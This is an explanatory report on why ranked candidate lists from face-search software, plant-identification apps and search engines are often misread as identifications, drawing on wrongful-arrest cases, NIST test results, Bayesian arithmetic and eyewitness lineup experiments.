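# How to present ranked candidate lists so that users do not read them as identifications

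## What a candidate list is and how it becomes an identification

A candidate list is the set of possible answers that a search, retrieval or classification system returns for a single query, usually with the highest-scoring answer at the top. Police face-search software, fingerprint databases, web search engines, recommendation services and phone apps that name a plant from a photograph all produce such lists. An identification is a claim that one particular candidate is the right answer. People who read candidate lists often act as if the first entry, or the entry they prefer, were already an identification. This report uses "collapse" to mean treating a list of possible answers as one established answer.

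Police work supplies unusually well-documented examples, because an arrest leaves emails, notes and a sworn warrant application behind it.

### The arrest of Robert Dillon

On 26 August 2024, a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber, at his home in Fort Myers, Florida. The charge was luring or enticing a child under twelve at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, a town more than 300 miles away that Dillon says he had never visited. Prosecutors dropped the case in October after his attorney gave them evidence that he had been at work that day, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026).

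The fullest account of how Dillon became a suspect is the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group that brings lawsuits, filed for him on 13 July 2026 against the city, two officers and the Jacksonville sheriff. A complaint is one side's case, made before any trial. Several of this complaint's central claims are made "upon information and belief", which means that the plaintiff thinks they are true but does not yet have direct proof.

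The incident happened in November 2023. An officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's security footage on a computer screen, and the investigator sent what Dillon's lawyers believe were these pictures to neighbouring agencies. The pictures were low-resolution, and the suspect's face was turned and partly in shadow. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through a face-search program, and the lawyers say it included Dillon in a list of possible matches. On 15 December the sergeant emailed the investigator, who noted the result as "a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon". The lawyers allege, on information and belief, that the sergeant did not pass on how many candidates the search had returned, what the others had scored, or any caution that the result was only a lead, and they see no sign that the investigator asked.

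That afternoon the investigator phoned Dillon, who remembers him saying "I'm convinced it was you". In January the restaurant's manager picked Dillon out of six photographs. This choice was not independent of the search, because the software had already selected Dillon for looking like the culprit, but it looked like a second piece of evidence. When the investigator applied for a warrant the following July, he repeated the sentence about the 93% match and added that the manager had chosen "the same subject identified" by the sergeant. According to the complaint, he left out that a search of licence-plate cameras had found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county, and that the manager knew the suspect as a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant the next day. The sergeant's search result had not changed since December, but the description of it had gone from a possible match to a "93%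 match", and then to a man whom the police had "identified".

In a statement that the ACLU quotes in the complaint, the Jacksonville Beach police declined to discuss the case but said that all warrant requests go to the State Attorney's Office and that only that office decides whether to proceed. After Dillon sued, both Jacksonville agencies told ABC News that they could not comment, Good Morning America reported.

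Everyone involved seems to agree that a face search result is only a lead. Jacksonville Beach's written policy on face searches described the results as "strictly investigative leads". The Jacksonville sheriff has said that he would probably throw out of his office anyone who offered him a face-recognition hit as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The Pinellas County sheriff's office runs FACES, a face database that many Florida agencies search. Its sheriff was a defendant in the June version of the suit, the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), but not in the July version, which does not name the program that produced the match. The office replied that results are "never 'matches'" and that the affair showed "a people problem", according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*.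 The office may well be right about who was at fault, but that does little to explain why officers who worked under the rule would act against it. The form in which the result reached them is one plausible part of the explanation.

### The parts of a search

The picture of the unknown man was the probe, the item used to search. The gallery is the stored collection that the software searches, which in police work often contains booking photographs and driving-licence pictures. The Pinellas database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022.

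The software converts each face into a template, a numerical code for its features, and compares the probe's template with those in the gallery. Each comparison yields a similarity score, the software's measure of how alike the two faces are. Some products give scores as percentages and others on a scale from zero to 1,000. A score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person. The software then sorts the gallery items by score, and the highest-scoring items form the candidate list.

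Whoever sets up the search has to decide where the list stops. One common rule, top-k, keeps the k highest-scoring candidates, whatever their scores. A top-20 search therefore returns twenty entries whether or not the unknown man's booking photograph is in the gallery. A list is target-present if the right answer is among the candidates shown and target-absent if it is not. A top-20 list can be target-absent even when the man's picture is in the gallery, if that picture ranked twenty-first.

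If a list shows k different people, at least k − 1 of them are the wrong person, and in a target-absent list all k are. According to the ACLU, the right face, if it is there, can rank far below first, and lists may run to dozens or even hundreds of faces. A reader cannot recognize a target-absent list from its layout, because it is also sorted, with one face on top. Dillon's lawyers do not give his rank or the length of the list, and they name no other suspect, so it is unclear whether the man in the footage was also on it.

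### Three claims about the first candidate

Three statements about the top entry sound alike and need quite different support.

Ranking first means only that a candidate resembles the probe more than any other face in the gallery does, by the software's own measure. This is also true in a target-absent search, because some face has to come first.

The order of a candidate list cannot establish that the top candidate is probably the right one. That depends on facts from outside the list, above all how often the right answer is in the gallery. Suppose (the figures are invented) that half of a police force's searches concern people who are in its gallery, and that the software ranks the right person first in nine out of ten of those. The top candidate is then right in 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of all searches, so a reader who says "probably" every time will be wrong more often than right. Better software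 could raise the figure to 50% at most, because the other half of the searches concern people who are not in the gallery.

Only the claim "This candidate is the right one" is an identification, and it needs evidence beyond the resemblance. Dillon's lawyers believe that the man in the footage had ordered his food online or through the restaurant's app, which would have tied the order to a payment method, a phone number or an email address. Such a record would be evidence of who the man was, regardless of what he looked like. The licence-plate search was weaker evidence, since people travel in other people's cars, but it was also independent of the face search, and it suggested that the man was not Dillon.

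"93% match" can have any of these meanings. The sergeant may have meant only that the resemblance score was high. An investigator or a judge who reads the phrase without the rest of the list can easily take it as a 93% probability, which many people would treat as certainty.

### Plants, illnesses and dates

Candidate lists for things other than faces have the same structure. Suppose a walker photographs a tall plant with flat clusters of white flowers, and an app offers wild carrot, cow parsley and hemlock, in that order. The photograph is the probe, and the species the app covers are the gallery. If the plant's species is not in the gallery, the list is target-absent, but the app still shows three names. The ranking supports the claim that the picture looks most like wild carrot. To identify the plant, the walker has to examine things the photograph may not show, such as whether the stem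 is hairy or, like hemlock's, smooth with purple blotches.

A doctor's list of possible diagnoses works in a similar way, with the symptoms and test results as the probe and the known diseases as the gallery. But a patient can have two of the listed illnesses at once, so the rule that at least k − 1 candidates are wrong no longer holds. The list may also not be ordered by likelihood. A doctor may put a heart attack first because it is the most dangerous thing to miss, while thinking indigestion more likely. Someone who then reads the top line as the doctor's best guess has misread the list, even if they don't collapse it into a single diagnosis.

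Someone might instead ask a search engine what year a town's bridge opened. The candidates it returns are ten web pages rather than ten years, and each page may or may not contain the right year. The top page may be about an older bridge on the same site. Several pages may be right, or several may have copied the same mistake, in which case their agreement adds as little evidence as the manager's choice of Dillon's photograph did.

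### Where a list collapses

Software can turn a candidate list into an identification before anyone sees the list. An app that displays only its highest-scoring species has in effect set k to 1, and the walker never learns that hemlock was a close second. Printing "match" above the top entry also encourages users to read it as an identification, though they can still look at the other candidates.

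A candidate list can also become an identification in the reader's judgement, when the reader sees all the alternatives and settles on one without further evidence. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a suit proceed against a detective accused of relying on a face-recognition match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported that the judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". That phrase is slightly inaccurate if the program worked as police face searches usually do, because it would have ranked pictures and left the detective to draw the conclusion.

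A candidate list can also become an identification when someone reports it to the next person. A murder case in Ohio shows this more clearly than Dillon's, because the record includes what the detective had. He had results from Clearview AI, a company whose software searches photographs gathered from the internet. The search had supplied "multiple photos of multiple people", according to the court record quoted in the ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which supports the defendant, Qeyeon Tolbert. Every page of the results carried a notice that they were investigative leads and needed independent verification. In his application for a search warrant, the detective wrote that police had "received an identification" of Tolbert from the "Fusion center", an office that pools information for police forces. He mentioned neither the face search nor the other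 people. The trial judge threw out the resulting evidence, and the prosecution has appealed.

If the allegations in Dillon's case are true, the list was narrowed before it reached the investigator, who received only one name and one number. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had done something similar before, according to the ACLU. In 2015, an analyst there sent detectives the photograph and criminal history of Willie Lynch and asserted that he was the likely culprit, although the software had rated the match as low confidence. The detectives later conceded that they had not received the pictures of the other possible matches. The complaint also describes a 2026 case in which the office called one of several possible candidates an "85% match"; he spent nearly three months in jail, although he had been at work 400 miles away at the time of the crime.

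Nobody knows how common this is. The best attempt at a count is a Washington Post investigation of January 2025, whose figures appear in Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*. The reporters identified 75 police departments that use face recognition. Forty shared records of cases that had led to arrests, and 23 of those kept records detailed enough to check. In 15 of the 23, officers had arrested people whom the software had suggested, with no independent evidence tying them to the crime. Slashdot reproduced passages from two police reports, one calling such a result a "100% match" and the other describing the software as "immediately and unquestionably" identifying a thief. The investigation counted departments, and a single bad arrest could put a department among the 15, so the figures don't give a rate per search. Written reports also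 don't show whether an officer who writes "100% match" believes it or is only writing what will get a warrant signed.

The difference matters to anyone who designs a format, because a remedy at one step may not carry over to the next. Clearview's notice was on every page the detective saw, but it did not get into the affidavit. Courts have begun to address the reporting step. EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) describes a June 2026 ruling by the New Jersey Supreme Court that prosecutors must disclose any use of face recognition and how they used it. Disclosure at that stage helps a defendant prepare for trial, but it comes too late to inform the judge who signed the warrant.

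### When taking the first item does no harm

Taking the first item is usually sensible. There is no single right recipe for lentil soup, so any of the first five results will do. Someone who searches for a bank by name and lands on the wrong branch's page will notice at once and go back.

Skipping a check on the first candidate makes sense when (1 − *p*) × *L* is smaller than *c*, where *p* is the probability that the candidate is right (or, where several answers would do, that it is one of them), *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong candidate, and *c* is the burden of a check that would catch the error. A gardener who wants a label for a flower bed can take the app's first suggestion, since a wrong label takes a minute to replace. If the same gardener plans to eat the root, even *p* = 0.99 leaves one chance in a hundred of eating something that may be hemlock, and looking at the stem takes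 little effort by comparison. Because *p* has to be a real probability, a similarity score of 93 cannot be used in its place.

The rule also assumes that whoever saves *c* is the one who stands to lose *L*. In a face search these are different people. The police could have requested the restaurant's order records with very little effort. Dillon paid $1,500 towards a bond and pledged his truck, could not work for about a month, and waited nearly a year for the arrest to come off his record. The same thing happens in ordinary use, with milder consequences. A birdwatcher who accepts an app's first guess for a private diary risks little, but if the sighting goes into a shared database, the people who later map the species from it inherit any error without having seen the list.

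## What scores and ranks do and do not say

The rule for skipping a check depends on *p*, the probability that the first candidate is right. An ordinary search does not calculate *p*, and deriving it from similarity scores requires information that the list does not contain.

### How software makes a list

In the simplest design, the software scores the probe's template against each of the *N* items in the gallery separately, although some products use an index instead. The software then sorts the results and keeps either the top *k* candidates or those that reach a minimum score, called a threshold.

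Operators set the score threshold according to their purpose. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests face-search software, describes the usual settings. Investigators with one photograph and plenty of time set the threshold to zero and ask for a fixed number of candidates. A passport office looking for fraud sets it high, because most applicants should not already be in the gallery under another name. If the office handles 10,000 applications a day and its staff can review ten cases an hour, it might choose a threshold at which 2.4% of innocent applications raise an alarm, which gives about 240 cases, or 24 hours of reviewing. The office chooses this threshold to match what its staff can review, so a candidate who clears it is worth a reviewer's time but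 may still be unlikely to be the same person as the applicant.

The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit left an unusually full record of one search, which *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs from court documents. The Michigan State Police used two programs to search about 49 million images for a match to a poor-quality still from a shop theft, and each program returned 243 candidates. An expired driving-licence photograph of Williams came ninth on one list, and an analyst then chose him as the lead. His current licence photograph was also in the gallery but appeared on neither list. Because the software scored individual pictures, two pictures of the same man were at least 235 places apart in the ranking that put the expired one ninth.

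### What the order leaves out

*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) points out that every search has a first-ranked image, whether or not the person is in the gallery. This matters less in a closed-set search, where the person must be in the gallery. Grother and colleagues give the examples of a cruise ship that has enrolled every passenger and dental records used to identify the victims of a plane crash. In a closed set, weak resemblance can still be good evidence, because the other candidates may fit even worse. Police searches are open-set, because some of the probes show people who are not in the gallery. Many academic tests nevertheless use only closed-set searches, so their "accuracy" scores leave out cases in which every candidate is wrong.

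Rank also does not show how close the scores are. An illustration in the NIST report has Pat first with a score of 3.142, Bob second with 2.998, Ben third with 1.602 and Zeke fourth with 0.707. Someone who sees only the order would not know that Pat and Bob are almost tied and that Ben is far behind. Bob might have ranked first with a slightly different photograph.

Printing the scores would show the gap, but the reader would still need to know the scale. In charts from NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), typical scores for wrong candidates run from about 2.8 to 3.1 in one program and from about 7,500 to 9,500 in another. Bob's 2.998 would be an ordinary score for a wrong candidate in the first program, but it couldn't be interpreted on the second program's scale. Scores also tend to rise with the size of the gallery, because a larger gallery contains more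 people who look like the probe.

A wide gap between scores can mislead even when the reader knows the scale. If the gallery contains the culprit's identical twin but not the culprit, the twin will usually rank first, perhaps by a wide margin. A low score does not prove innocence either, because a bad photograph of the right person also scores low. Grother and colleagues write that face-search programs "are not built to do exclusion".

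### Percentages that have to add up to 100

The plant app from the earlier example has a different problem if it gives percentages. Many classifiers turn raw scores into percentages with a function called softmax. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total, so the percentages always add up to 100.

Suppose the app covers only three species and gives a photograph raw scores of 4 for wild carrot, 1 for cow parsley and 0 for hemlock. Softmax raises e to each score, which gives about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so wild carrot gets 54.6 / 58.3, or 94%. Now the walker photographs giant hogweed, which the app does not cover, and the raw scores are −2, −5 and −6. Wild carrot gets 94% again, because softmax uses only the differences between the scores, which are the same as before. The low raw scores were a sign that all three species fit badly, but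 the percentages do not show this.

The 94% is best read as meaning that the plant is probably wild carrot if it is one of these three. Adding a "none of these" category helps, but developers have to train it on examples from outside the list, and they cannot collect examples of everything. A face search without softmax avoids this defect because all its scores can be low at once, but users lose that information if they see only the ranking.

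### False matches in a large gallery

A threshold is the usual way to let an open-set search return nothing. How well it works depends on *f*, the probability that a comparison between two different people reaches the threshold by chance. If the person in the probe is not in the gallery, one comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − *f*. All *N* comparisons avoid one with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*, provided that they are independent, meaning that one false match makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

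1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*,

and the average number of false matches is *N* × *f*.

For Florida's FACES database, *N* is about 38.5 million. If *f* is one in ten million, a search for someone who is not in the gallery produces about 3.9 false matches on average, and the chance of at least one is 98%. If *f* is one in a hundred million, the average falls to 0.39, but the chance of at least one is still 32%. These values of *f* are invented, and no public source links them to FACES or to the search that produced Dillon's name.

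Real programs can do much better under good conditions. Grother and colleagues ran about 331,000 searches for people who were absent from a gallery of 12 million, or almost four trillion comparisons. At a threshold where one search in 400 gave a false positive, they calculated an *f* of about one in five billion. With that *f*, a gallery of Florida's size would give a false match in fewer than one search in a hundred, but an investigator who sets the threshold to zero gets none of this protection. Strict thresholds also reject some correct candidates. When the researchers allowed false positives in only one search in a thousand, the two best programs of 2021 missed between 3% and 5% of the people who were in the gallery.

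The independence assumption is only roughly true. The Florida figure counts images, and a driver who has renewed a licence several times may have several of them. A search may return all of that driver's images or none, depending on whether the driver resembles the probe. The average number of false matches stays at *N* × *f*, but they are concentrated in fewer searches, so the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives. Relatives of the person in the probe have a similar effect. The formula can also fail for programs that search through an index or adjust their scores to the size of the gallery. The formula is useful for seeing why "one in ten million" may be a poor error rate, but it is less reliable for predicting what a particular system will do.

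### How often the first candidate is right

A hypothetical police force runs 1,000 searches. In 500 of them, the person being searched for is in the gallery. The software ranks that person first in 400 of those searches, puts them lower on the list in 50, and leaves them off it in the other 50.

The first candidate is then right in 400 of the 1,000 searches, or 40%, and a lower-ranked candidate is right in 50, or 5%. In the other 550, or 55%, the right person is not on the list, because 500 of those searches concern people outside the gallery and 50 concern people in the gallery whom the software did not list. A user who always accepts the first candidate is wrong 60% of the time, even though the software's maker could truthfully advertise that it ranks the right person first in 80% of searches for people in the gallery.

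A reader who distrusts the first candidate and looks carefully through the others gains little. Even a perfect reader of these lists could find the right person in only 45% of searches, so the most common correct response is to choose nobody.

### What a high score adds

The score of the first candidate should change these figures. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows by how much. Suppose that past searches with known answers show how often the first score is "high", meaning above some chosen level. It is high in 70% of searches in which the first candidate is right, in 20% of those in which another candidate is right, and in 10% of those in which nobody is. (These figures are invented too.)

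| Who is right | All searches | First score high | First score lower |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The first candidate | 400 | 280 | 120 |
| Another candidate | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Nobody on the list | 550 | 55 | 495 |
| Total | 1,000 | 345 | 655 |

Among the 345 searches with a high first score, the first candidate is right in 280, or 81%. Written as Bayes' rule, the calculation is

(0.40 × 0.70) / (0.40 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.55 × 0.10) = 0.28 / 0.345 ≈ 0.81.

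No candidate is right in 16% of these searches, and a candidate other than the first is right in 3%. A score can be very informative, because when the first candidate's score is lower, that candidate is right in only 18% of searches and no candidate is right in 76%.

But the result depends heavily on the other numbers. If only 10% of the searches were for people in the gallery, and nothing else changed, the first candidate would be right in 38% of the searches with a high score. A larger gallery would also weaken the evidence. According to earlier work reviewed in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), adding people to a gallery raises the scores of wrong candidates but hardly changes those of right ones. If that raised the share of high scores among searches for people not in the gallery from 10% to 20%, the 81% would fall to 70%.

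Doing the calculation for a real search requires knowing how often the people in such probes are in the gallery, how often the software then ranks them first or lower, and how often high scores occur in each of the three situations. The scores have to come from the same program, with a similar gallery and similar photographs. How often the person is in the gallery is probably the hardest to find out, because the police learn this only when they solve the case by other means. According to the complaint, Dillon's investigator had one percentage and none of these figures.

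With enough searches whose answers are known, an agency could convert its scores into calibrated probabilities. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the candidates labelled 80% turn out to be right. In the invented example, the agency could print "81%" beside first candidates with high scores and "18%" beside the rest. These labels would stop being calibrated if the agency began searching for more people from outside the gallery, even if nobody changed the software. For the same reason, a plant app calibrated only on the species it covers can be badly overconfident about everything else.

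Calibration alone does not make a label useful. If the agency printed "40%" beside every first candidate, its labels would be perfectly calibrated over these 1,000 searches but would not help anyone tell a good lead from a bad one.

Other entries in the list can be evidence too. Police galleries often hold several pictures of one person, and a chance resemblance from a beard or the lighting in one picture may not carry over to the next. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* reports experiments that used good probes and searched for each one both with and without the right person in the gallery. When the second-ranked picture was also of the top candidate, the probability that the person in the probe was in the gallery was about 85%. That figure depends on half the searches being for someone in the gallery. If only one in ten were, Bayes' rule would lower it to about 39%. By this reasoning, Williams's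 two licence photographs would have been evidence against a match, since only the old one appeared in either list.

### How NIST measures face search

NIST reports two main error rates. The miss rate, formally the false negative identification rate, is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person both within a chosen number of top ranks and at or above a chosen threshold. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return anyone at or above the threshold. Neither rate is the probability that a given candidate is the right person, which also depends on what share of all searches are for people in the gallery.

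News reports easily obscure what an accuracy figure measures. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* stated in 2023 that an Idemia program had "correctly matched 99.88 percent of 12 million faces", but 12 million was the size of the gallery. In the 2021 edition of the test, NIST searched that gallery for about 155,000 people who were in it. A figure like 99.88% is the share of such searches that succeed, not the share of returned candidates that are right.

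NIST has continued to update its results. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in all the mugshot tests and had cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, but it gave no error rates. Neurotechnology, another company that entered the test, gives a fuller breakdown of NIST's March 2023 results on its page *FRVT 1:N Identification*. The table shows the miss rate of the most accurate program in each test, which may differ from test to test. In the last column, the threshold allows false positives in 0.3% of searches for people outside the gallery.

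| Type of photograph | Gallery | Right person not ranked first | Right person below the threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mugshots | 12 million | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Border crossings | 1.6 million | 0.09% | 0.16% |
| Cheap webcams | 1.6 million | 0.54% | 0.65% |
| Self-service kiosks | 1.6 million | 3.87% | 4.77% |
| Side views | 1.6 million | 5.17% | 5.89% |

With a good photograph, such as a mugshot, the best programs almost always rank the right person first if that person is in the gallery, and most of the remaining doubt is about whether the person is there at all. Programs have also improved quickly on worse pictures. Grother and colleagues reported in 2021 that even the more accurate programs often had error rates above 20% on kiosk photographs, which show travellers looking down at a touchscreen, sometimes with part of the face outside the frame.

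The choice of program still matters a great deal. Neurotechnology's program failed to rank the right person first in 5.1% of the kiosk searches, not far behind the best program. With the threshold in place, it missed the right person in 24.1%. So in at least 19% of the searches, it ranked the right person first but with a score too low to distinguish them reliably from a lookalike. A company could honestly advertise the 5.1%, but a user who relied on high scores would lose about one in five of the right answers that the ranking had found.

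### Surveillance pictures

None of the photographs in the table came from a security camera. A traveller at a kiosk at least stands directly in front of the lens, whereas a security camera may catch a small, blurred face from above. A forensic standards group quoted by Merino and colleagues writes that face-search systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the centres of the eyes, and warns that 64 may be enough only in ideal conditions.

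*Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) tested whether agreement among several face-matching programs could reveal that the person in the probe was in the gallery. If all the programs rank the same person first, the method takes this as a sign that the person is there. In one gallery, with ten programs and the original photographs, the method was right 97.1% of the time. With the most degraded versions, it was right 62.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nearly all of the loss came from people who were in the gallery. The method recognized their presence in only 27.7% of cases because the programs no longer agreed on who came first. When a picture is this bad, disagreement among programs is therefore weak evidence that the person is missing from the gallery.

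A human check may not make up for poor image quality. Merino and colleagues asked people to compare a good photograph with a degraded one and decide whether both showed the same person. When the degraded photograph had ten pixels between the eyes, they were right 50.7% of the time, which is about chance, but their average confidence was 77%.

Dillon's lawyers believe that the probe in his case fell below the minimum standards for image quality. The FACES training materials state that poor images affect the results, but according to the ACLU they set no numerical minimum for image quality below which officers should not run a search. Mugshot results like those in the table do not show how reliable a 93% score from such a picture was.

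## Why people choose someone from a lineup

In the invented police force's searches, the correct response was most often to choose nobody. The best evidence on how readily people do this comes from research on police lineups, in which a witness sees several faces and says which, if any, is the culprit's. Psychologists have run lineup experiments since the 1970s, and participants often choose someone when the culprit is not there.

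### The lineup experiment

A police lineup, today usually a set of photographs, contains one suspect and several fillers, who are people the police know to be innocent. Lineups in the United States typically have five fillers, while Germany requires at least seven, Britain eight and Canada nine. The police know that a witness who picks a filler is wrong, but they can't be sure that a witness who picks the suspect is right.

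Experimenters get around this by staging the crime. *Toward a more comprehensive modeling of sequential lineups* (Kellen and McAdoo, 2022) describes the usual design. Participants watch a video of a mock crime and then look at about six photographs. In the target-present version, one photograph shows the culprit. In the target-absent version, an innocent person takes the culprit's place, as if the police had arrested the wrong person. Participants can choose the suspect, choose a filler, or reject the lineup by choosing nobody, which is the only correct response when the target is absent.

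Real witnesses make the same mistakes. In a 2012 field study of 1,039 lineups in England, Horry and colleagues found that about 40% of all identifications were of fillers (reported in Therre, Bell and colleagues, 2024, *On the possible advantages of combining small lineups with instructions*).

### Who looks most like him?

The psychologist Gary Wells explained mistaken identifications by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. A witness who makes a relative judgement picks the face in the lineup that looks most like the culprit. A witness who makes an absolute judgement compares a single face with memory and decides whether it is the culprit's. Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?*, explain that relative judgements give witnesses a reason to choose someone even if they remember little or the culprit is absent, because some face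 always looks more like the culprit than the others do. The software that produces a ranked candidate list has already made the relative comparison, but the reader still has to judge whether any candidate is the right person.

The case of Uriah Courtney shows how a witness's choice of the most similar face can be mistaken for an identification. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025), a chapter in a manual for US judges, describes how the victim of a sexual assault viewed six photographs. She said that Courtney's was "most similar" but that she was "not sure", and put her confidence at 60%. She and a passer-by had described a man with a goatee. Only two of the five fillers had any facial hair, and Courtney's goatee was the most conspicuous. At the trial she said, "I will never forget what he looks like." Courtney had served eight years of a life sentence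 when DNA tests excluded him and pointed to another man.

*Eyewitness Identification Procedures* (Wells, Small et al., 1998) recommends that police warn witnesses that the culprit might not be present and record a witness's confidence at the time of the identification. Courtney's case shows the value of recording confidence then, since the 60% was a much better guide than what the jury heard. The effect of the warning is easier to study with a model that separates recognition from guessing.

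### Recognizing and guessing

The two-high-threshold model, developed by psychologists in Düsseldorf, explains lineup responses with four probabilities:

| Symbol | Probability that the witness … |
|---|---|
| *dP* | detects that the culprit is present, and identifies him |
| *dA* | detects that the culprit is absent, and rejects the lineup |
| *b* | picks the suspect because he stands out from the fillers, having detected nothing |
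| *g* | picks someone by guessing, having neither detected anything nor picked a suspect who stands out |

A guess lands on any one of the *n* people in the lineup with probability 1/*n*. The chance that a witness accuses the innocent suspect in a target-absent lineup is therefore

(1 − *dA*) × [*b* + (1 − *b*) × *g*/*n*],

and the chance that a witness identifies the culprit in a target-present lineup is

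*dP* + (1 − *dP*) × [*b* + (1 − *b*) × *g*/*n*].

The second formula shows that some correct identifications are lucky guesses. "Guessing" here covers every choice that the model does not attribute to detection or to a suspect who stands out, so a witness who sincerely picks the closest match may count as guessing.

In *Experimental validation of a multinomial processing tree model*, Winter, Menne and colleagues (2022) checked whether each probability responds to what it is supposed to measure. They ran four experiments with 742 to 772 participants each. The percentages below come from their counts for lineups that showed all six faces at once.

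When researchers cut the video of a crime from 130 seconds to 13, the share of culprits whom participants identified fell from 38% to 17%. But in lineups without the culprit, the share of participants who chose someone rose from 46% to 53%. The researchers attribute this increase to a known tendency to make up for poor memory by guessing.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave every filler a large birthmark, so the suspect was the only person without one. Participants accused the innocent suspect 16% of the time, compared with 8% in the fair lineups. In the third experiment, the researchers told some participants that the culprit was likely to be in each lineup and others that he was unlikely to be. In lineups without the culprit, the first group chose someone in 56% of their responses, compared with 37% for the second group.

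The fourth experiment tested whether people can notice that the culprit is missing. In some lineups without the culprit, the researchers put large birthmarks on all six faces, which gave participants an obvious reason to rule everyone out. Participants still chose someone 44% of the time, compared with 51% when the faces had no birthmarks.

In ordinary lineups, the estimates of *dA* are close to zero, mostly between 0.03 and 0.05. According to this model, people who correctly reject a lineup have rarely noticed that the culprit is missing. Usually they have recognized nobody and have not guessed, so anything that encourages guessing will turn some correct rejections into false identifications.

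### Warning witnesses that the culprit is probably absent

Therre and colleagues tested whether a warning could make smaller lineups safe. Earlier work had suggested that witnesses recognize the culprit more often among three faces than among six. But a guess among three faces picks the suspect one time in three instead of one time in six, which puts an innocent suspect at greater risk. A warning that reduced guessing enough might cancel out the added risk.

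In the first experiment, 1,006 participants watched a video in which four men dressed as Bayern Munich fans abused a fan of a rival football club at a bus stop. Each participant then saw four lineups, two with one of the culprits and two without. The innocent suspects were similar-looking actors from a second version of the video, which the participant had not seen. The lineups had three or six faces, shown one at a time. Some participants read neutral instructions, which said that the culprit might not be there. The others read that he was unlikely to be there and that they should choose someone only if they were very certain, and saw a reminder before every lineup. The second experiment repeated the design with 1,027 new participants but showed all the faces at once.

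The percentages in this table come from the response counts of both experiments.

| Presentation | Faces | Instructions | Culprit identified when present | Innocent suspect chosen when culprit absent | Anyone chosen when culprit absent |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One at a time | 6 | Neutral | 31% | 15% | 66% |
| One at a time | 6 | Warning | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| One at a time | 3 | Neutral | 51% | 26% | 58% |
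| One at a time | 3 | Warning | 42% | 14% | 39% |
| All at once | 6 | Neutral | 36% | 12% | 47% |
| All at once | 6 | Warning | 29% | 8% | 30% |
| All at once | 3 | Neutral | 49% | 18% | 45% |
| All at once | 3 | Warning | 43% | 15% | 33% |

The neutral instructions included the usual advice that the culprit might be absent, but participants still chose someone from roughly half or more of the target-absent lineups. The stronger warning lowered this rate by 12 to 19 percentage points, but it also lowered the rate of correct identifications by 6 to 9 points.

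Many of the correct identifications lost with the warning were probably lucky guesses, but the warning may well suppress some real recognition too. Therre and colleagues conclude that it reduced guessing without affecting recognition. For six faces shown one at a time with neutral instructions, they estimate *dP* at 0.19, although participants identified 31% of the culprits. On that estimate, nearly two in five correct identifications did not come from recognition. But the estimate of *dP* was lower with the warning in all four of their comparisons and in both of Winter and colleagues' comparisons. None of these differences was statistically significant, though one came close (*p* = 0.054).

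Participants identified the culprit more often with the proposed combination of three faces and a warning than with the standard lineup of six faces and neutral instructions (42% against 31% in the first experiment, 43% against 36% in the second). The rates at which they accused the innocent suspect did not differ significantly, and Therre and colleagues conclude that these rates are equal. That conclusion is reasonable for the first experiment, where the rates were 14.5% and 14.8%. In the second they were 15.4% and 12.1%, which is also consistent with a real increase of several points. A police force that cared most about protecting innocent suspects would do better to keep six faces and add the warning.

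The warning was untrue, since half of the lineups contained a culprit, but someone searching a gallery that usually lacks the right person could give a similar warning honestly. The warning also combined a statement about the odds with a request for certainty and repeated reminders, so the experiments cannot show which part worked.

The order of the faces also affects whom people choose. In *Lineup position affects guessing-based selection but not culprit-presence detection*, Mayer, Bell and colleagues (2024) placed culprits, innocent suspects and fillers at random in six-face lineups. They showed the faces in a row to 2,586 people and one at a time to another 2,581. In both experiments, participants were more likely to choose the first person by guessing than anyone else, but they were no better at recognizing a culprit in that position. Many police officers already avoid putting the suspect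 first, whereas a ranked candidate list always puts the strongest candidate there.

### One face at a time or all at once

In 1985, Rod Lindsay and Wells proposed the sequential lineup to prevent relative judgements. The witness sees one face at a time and answers yes or no before seeing the next. The lineup ends at the first yes. Since witnesses cannot compare all the faces before they answer, Lindsay and Wells expected them to compare each face with their memory of the culprit.

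In early studies, sequential lineups led to far fewer accusations of innocent suspects than simultaneous lineups, which show all the faces together, and only slightly fewer identifications of culprits. Canada, the United Kingdom and about 30% of US jurisdictions adopted some version of the procedure. But the lost identifications were not trivial, and *Sequential Lineup Presentation*, a later paper that Lindsay co-wrote, acknowledges that they made adoption controversial.

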